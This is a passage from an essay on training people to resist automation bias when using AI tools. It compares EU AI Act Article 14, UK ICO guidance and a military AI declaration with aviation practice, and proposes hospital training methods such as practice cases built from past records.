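Making users aware of automation bias is a modest aim. Explaining the bias to the students in Skitka's study reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A provider could argue that it had enabled awareness by adding a paragraph about the bias to its manual, but the evidence gives little reason to expect this to change users' behaviour much. A stronger standard would require the provider to measure how often typical users follow the system's wrong answers.

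Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions, for instance in some police work. Requiring separate decisions makes it harder for each person to leave some of the checking to the other. The pairs of students in Skitka's experiment could do that because they shared one task, and they made as many errors as students who worked alone.

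If two people each accepted 40% of false matches and their errors were unrelated, both would accept 16% of those matches (0.4 × 0.4). The real figure is likely to be higher, because both people see the same suggested match, and a face that fools one will often fool the other.

### UK guidance and the military declaration

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives more detail on what a course should contain. Its *Task 5* guidance, for organisations whose staff use AI to help make decisions about people, recommends teaching those staff the basics of machine learning, the limits of statistical predictions, and how to apply a prediction to one person's circumstances. It also advises trainers not to portray AI as human-like.

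Unlike Article 14, the guidance covers algorithm aversion, which it calls "automation-distrust bias", as well as automation bias. A course on both would be less likely than one on automation bias alone to make staff reject good advice along with bad.

The ICO also notes that staff may follow a system because they fear being held liable if they disagree with it. Training in statistics will not remove that fear if an employer investigates every override but never asks why someone accepted a bad recommendation. The guidance therefore recommends clear accountability as well as training.

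The ICO asks trainers to use examples of misjudgements, but the main gap is that it does not specify that staff should practise with the system while it makes real errors, as in the Berlin experiments.

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI is broader and less detailed. Its training provision covers people who approve the use of military AI as well as those who operate it, which is sensible because a commander who approves a target may know less about the system than the analyst who entered the data. The declaration is not legally binding and lets each state decide what counts as sufficient understanding.

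Kahn and colleagues also quote a provisional text from May 2025, in which a United Nations group of government experts on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. This wording could cover changes to the interface or the chain of command as well as training. A state could easily claim that rote drills like those of the Patriot crews satisfy the declaration's request for training.

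### Where the comparison with pilots breaks down

Aviation has the most developed system of training for people who work with automation, but it may not suit AI tools that change often. Pilots train on one certified aircraft that may change little for years, whereas a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot from one month to the next. A doctor trained in spring may by autumn be checking for mistakes that the tool no longer makes, and missing new ones.

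An LLM also does many more kinds of tasks than an autopilot, so it is much harder to give its users the practice with every kind of failure that the Berlin researchers recommended.

When an engine fails, the aircraft swings to one side and alarms sound, so much of the training is about what to do next. But Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs. A doctor can easily correct a wrong dose after noticing it, but it is hard to notice because it looks like any other dose.

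Unreliable airspeed is a closer match because a false speed can look normal. Pilots therefore learn which speed to expect from a given engine power and nose angle. A pharmacist can similarly check an LLM's dose against a standard reference, but a doctor considering an unusual diagnosis may have no reference that settles the question as quickly.

### Practices that still work

Hospitals can keep showing staff how an AI fails, even when it is updated often, by building practice cases from old records. Suppose a hospital runs the current version of a diagnostic aid on the records of 1,000 past patients whose diagnoses are now certain. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, it will make about 50 real errors. A trainer can mix eight of them with 32 correct answers for a 40-case session, and repeat the process when the developer releases a new version. These errors would be more realistic than those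 the researchers planted in the physician trials.

This session could make doctors too suspicious, because 20% of the answers in it are wrong, compared with 5% in real use. The trainer should tell them the real rate and count the right answers they reject as well as the wrong ones they accept. The session would also be a poor licensing test. If a doctor catches six of the eight errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 35% to 97%. A whole department's results would be much more informative.

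Airport security screeners get practice during real work. Software adds pictures of weapons to some X-ray images of passengers' bags, then tells the screeners whether they spotted the weapons. A hospital could similarly add deliberate errors to an AI's advice, but only if it revealed each one before anyone acted on it. Even then, many doctors might reasonably object to receiving false information about a real patient.

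A type rating for each AI product would be hard to maintain, but a hospital could authorise staff by task instead. A doctor might use an LLM to summarise records straight away, but use it for doses only after practising with its dosing errors. The FAA's graded approach to changes is also worth copying. After an update, the hospital could rerun old cases on the tool. If the tool makes the same kinds of error, a short notice may be enough, but if it makes a new kind, staff would need another practice session. The developer would have to announce updates, which the hospital can require in its contract.

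Confidential reporting should carry over too, and it would collect near misses that don't qualify as serious incidents under the EU AI Act. But people can report only what they notice, and a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may never find out, whereas pilots usually know when they have nearly hit something. Reporting therefore needs to be combined with random checks of advice that staff accepted, like the sample of green outputs in the traffic-light example.

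The case for keeping manual skills may be even stronger in medicine than in aviation, because after AI was introduced, doctors working without it detected fewer adenomas than before. Pilots can practise by briefly switching off the automation in good weather, but switching off AI for some patients would deprive them of anything it might have caught. A radiologist can avoid this by reading some scans alone and writing down a diagnosis before looking at the AI's output.
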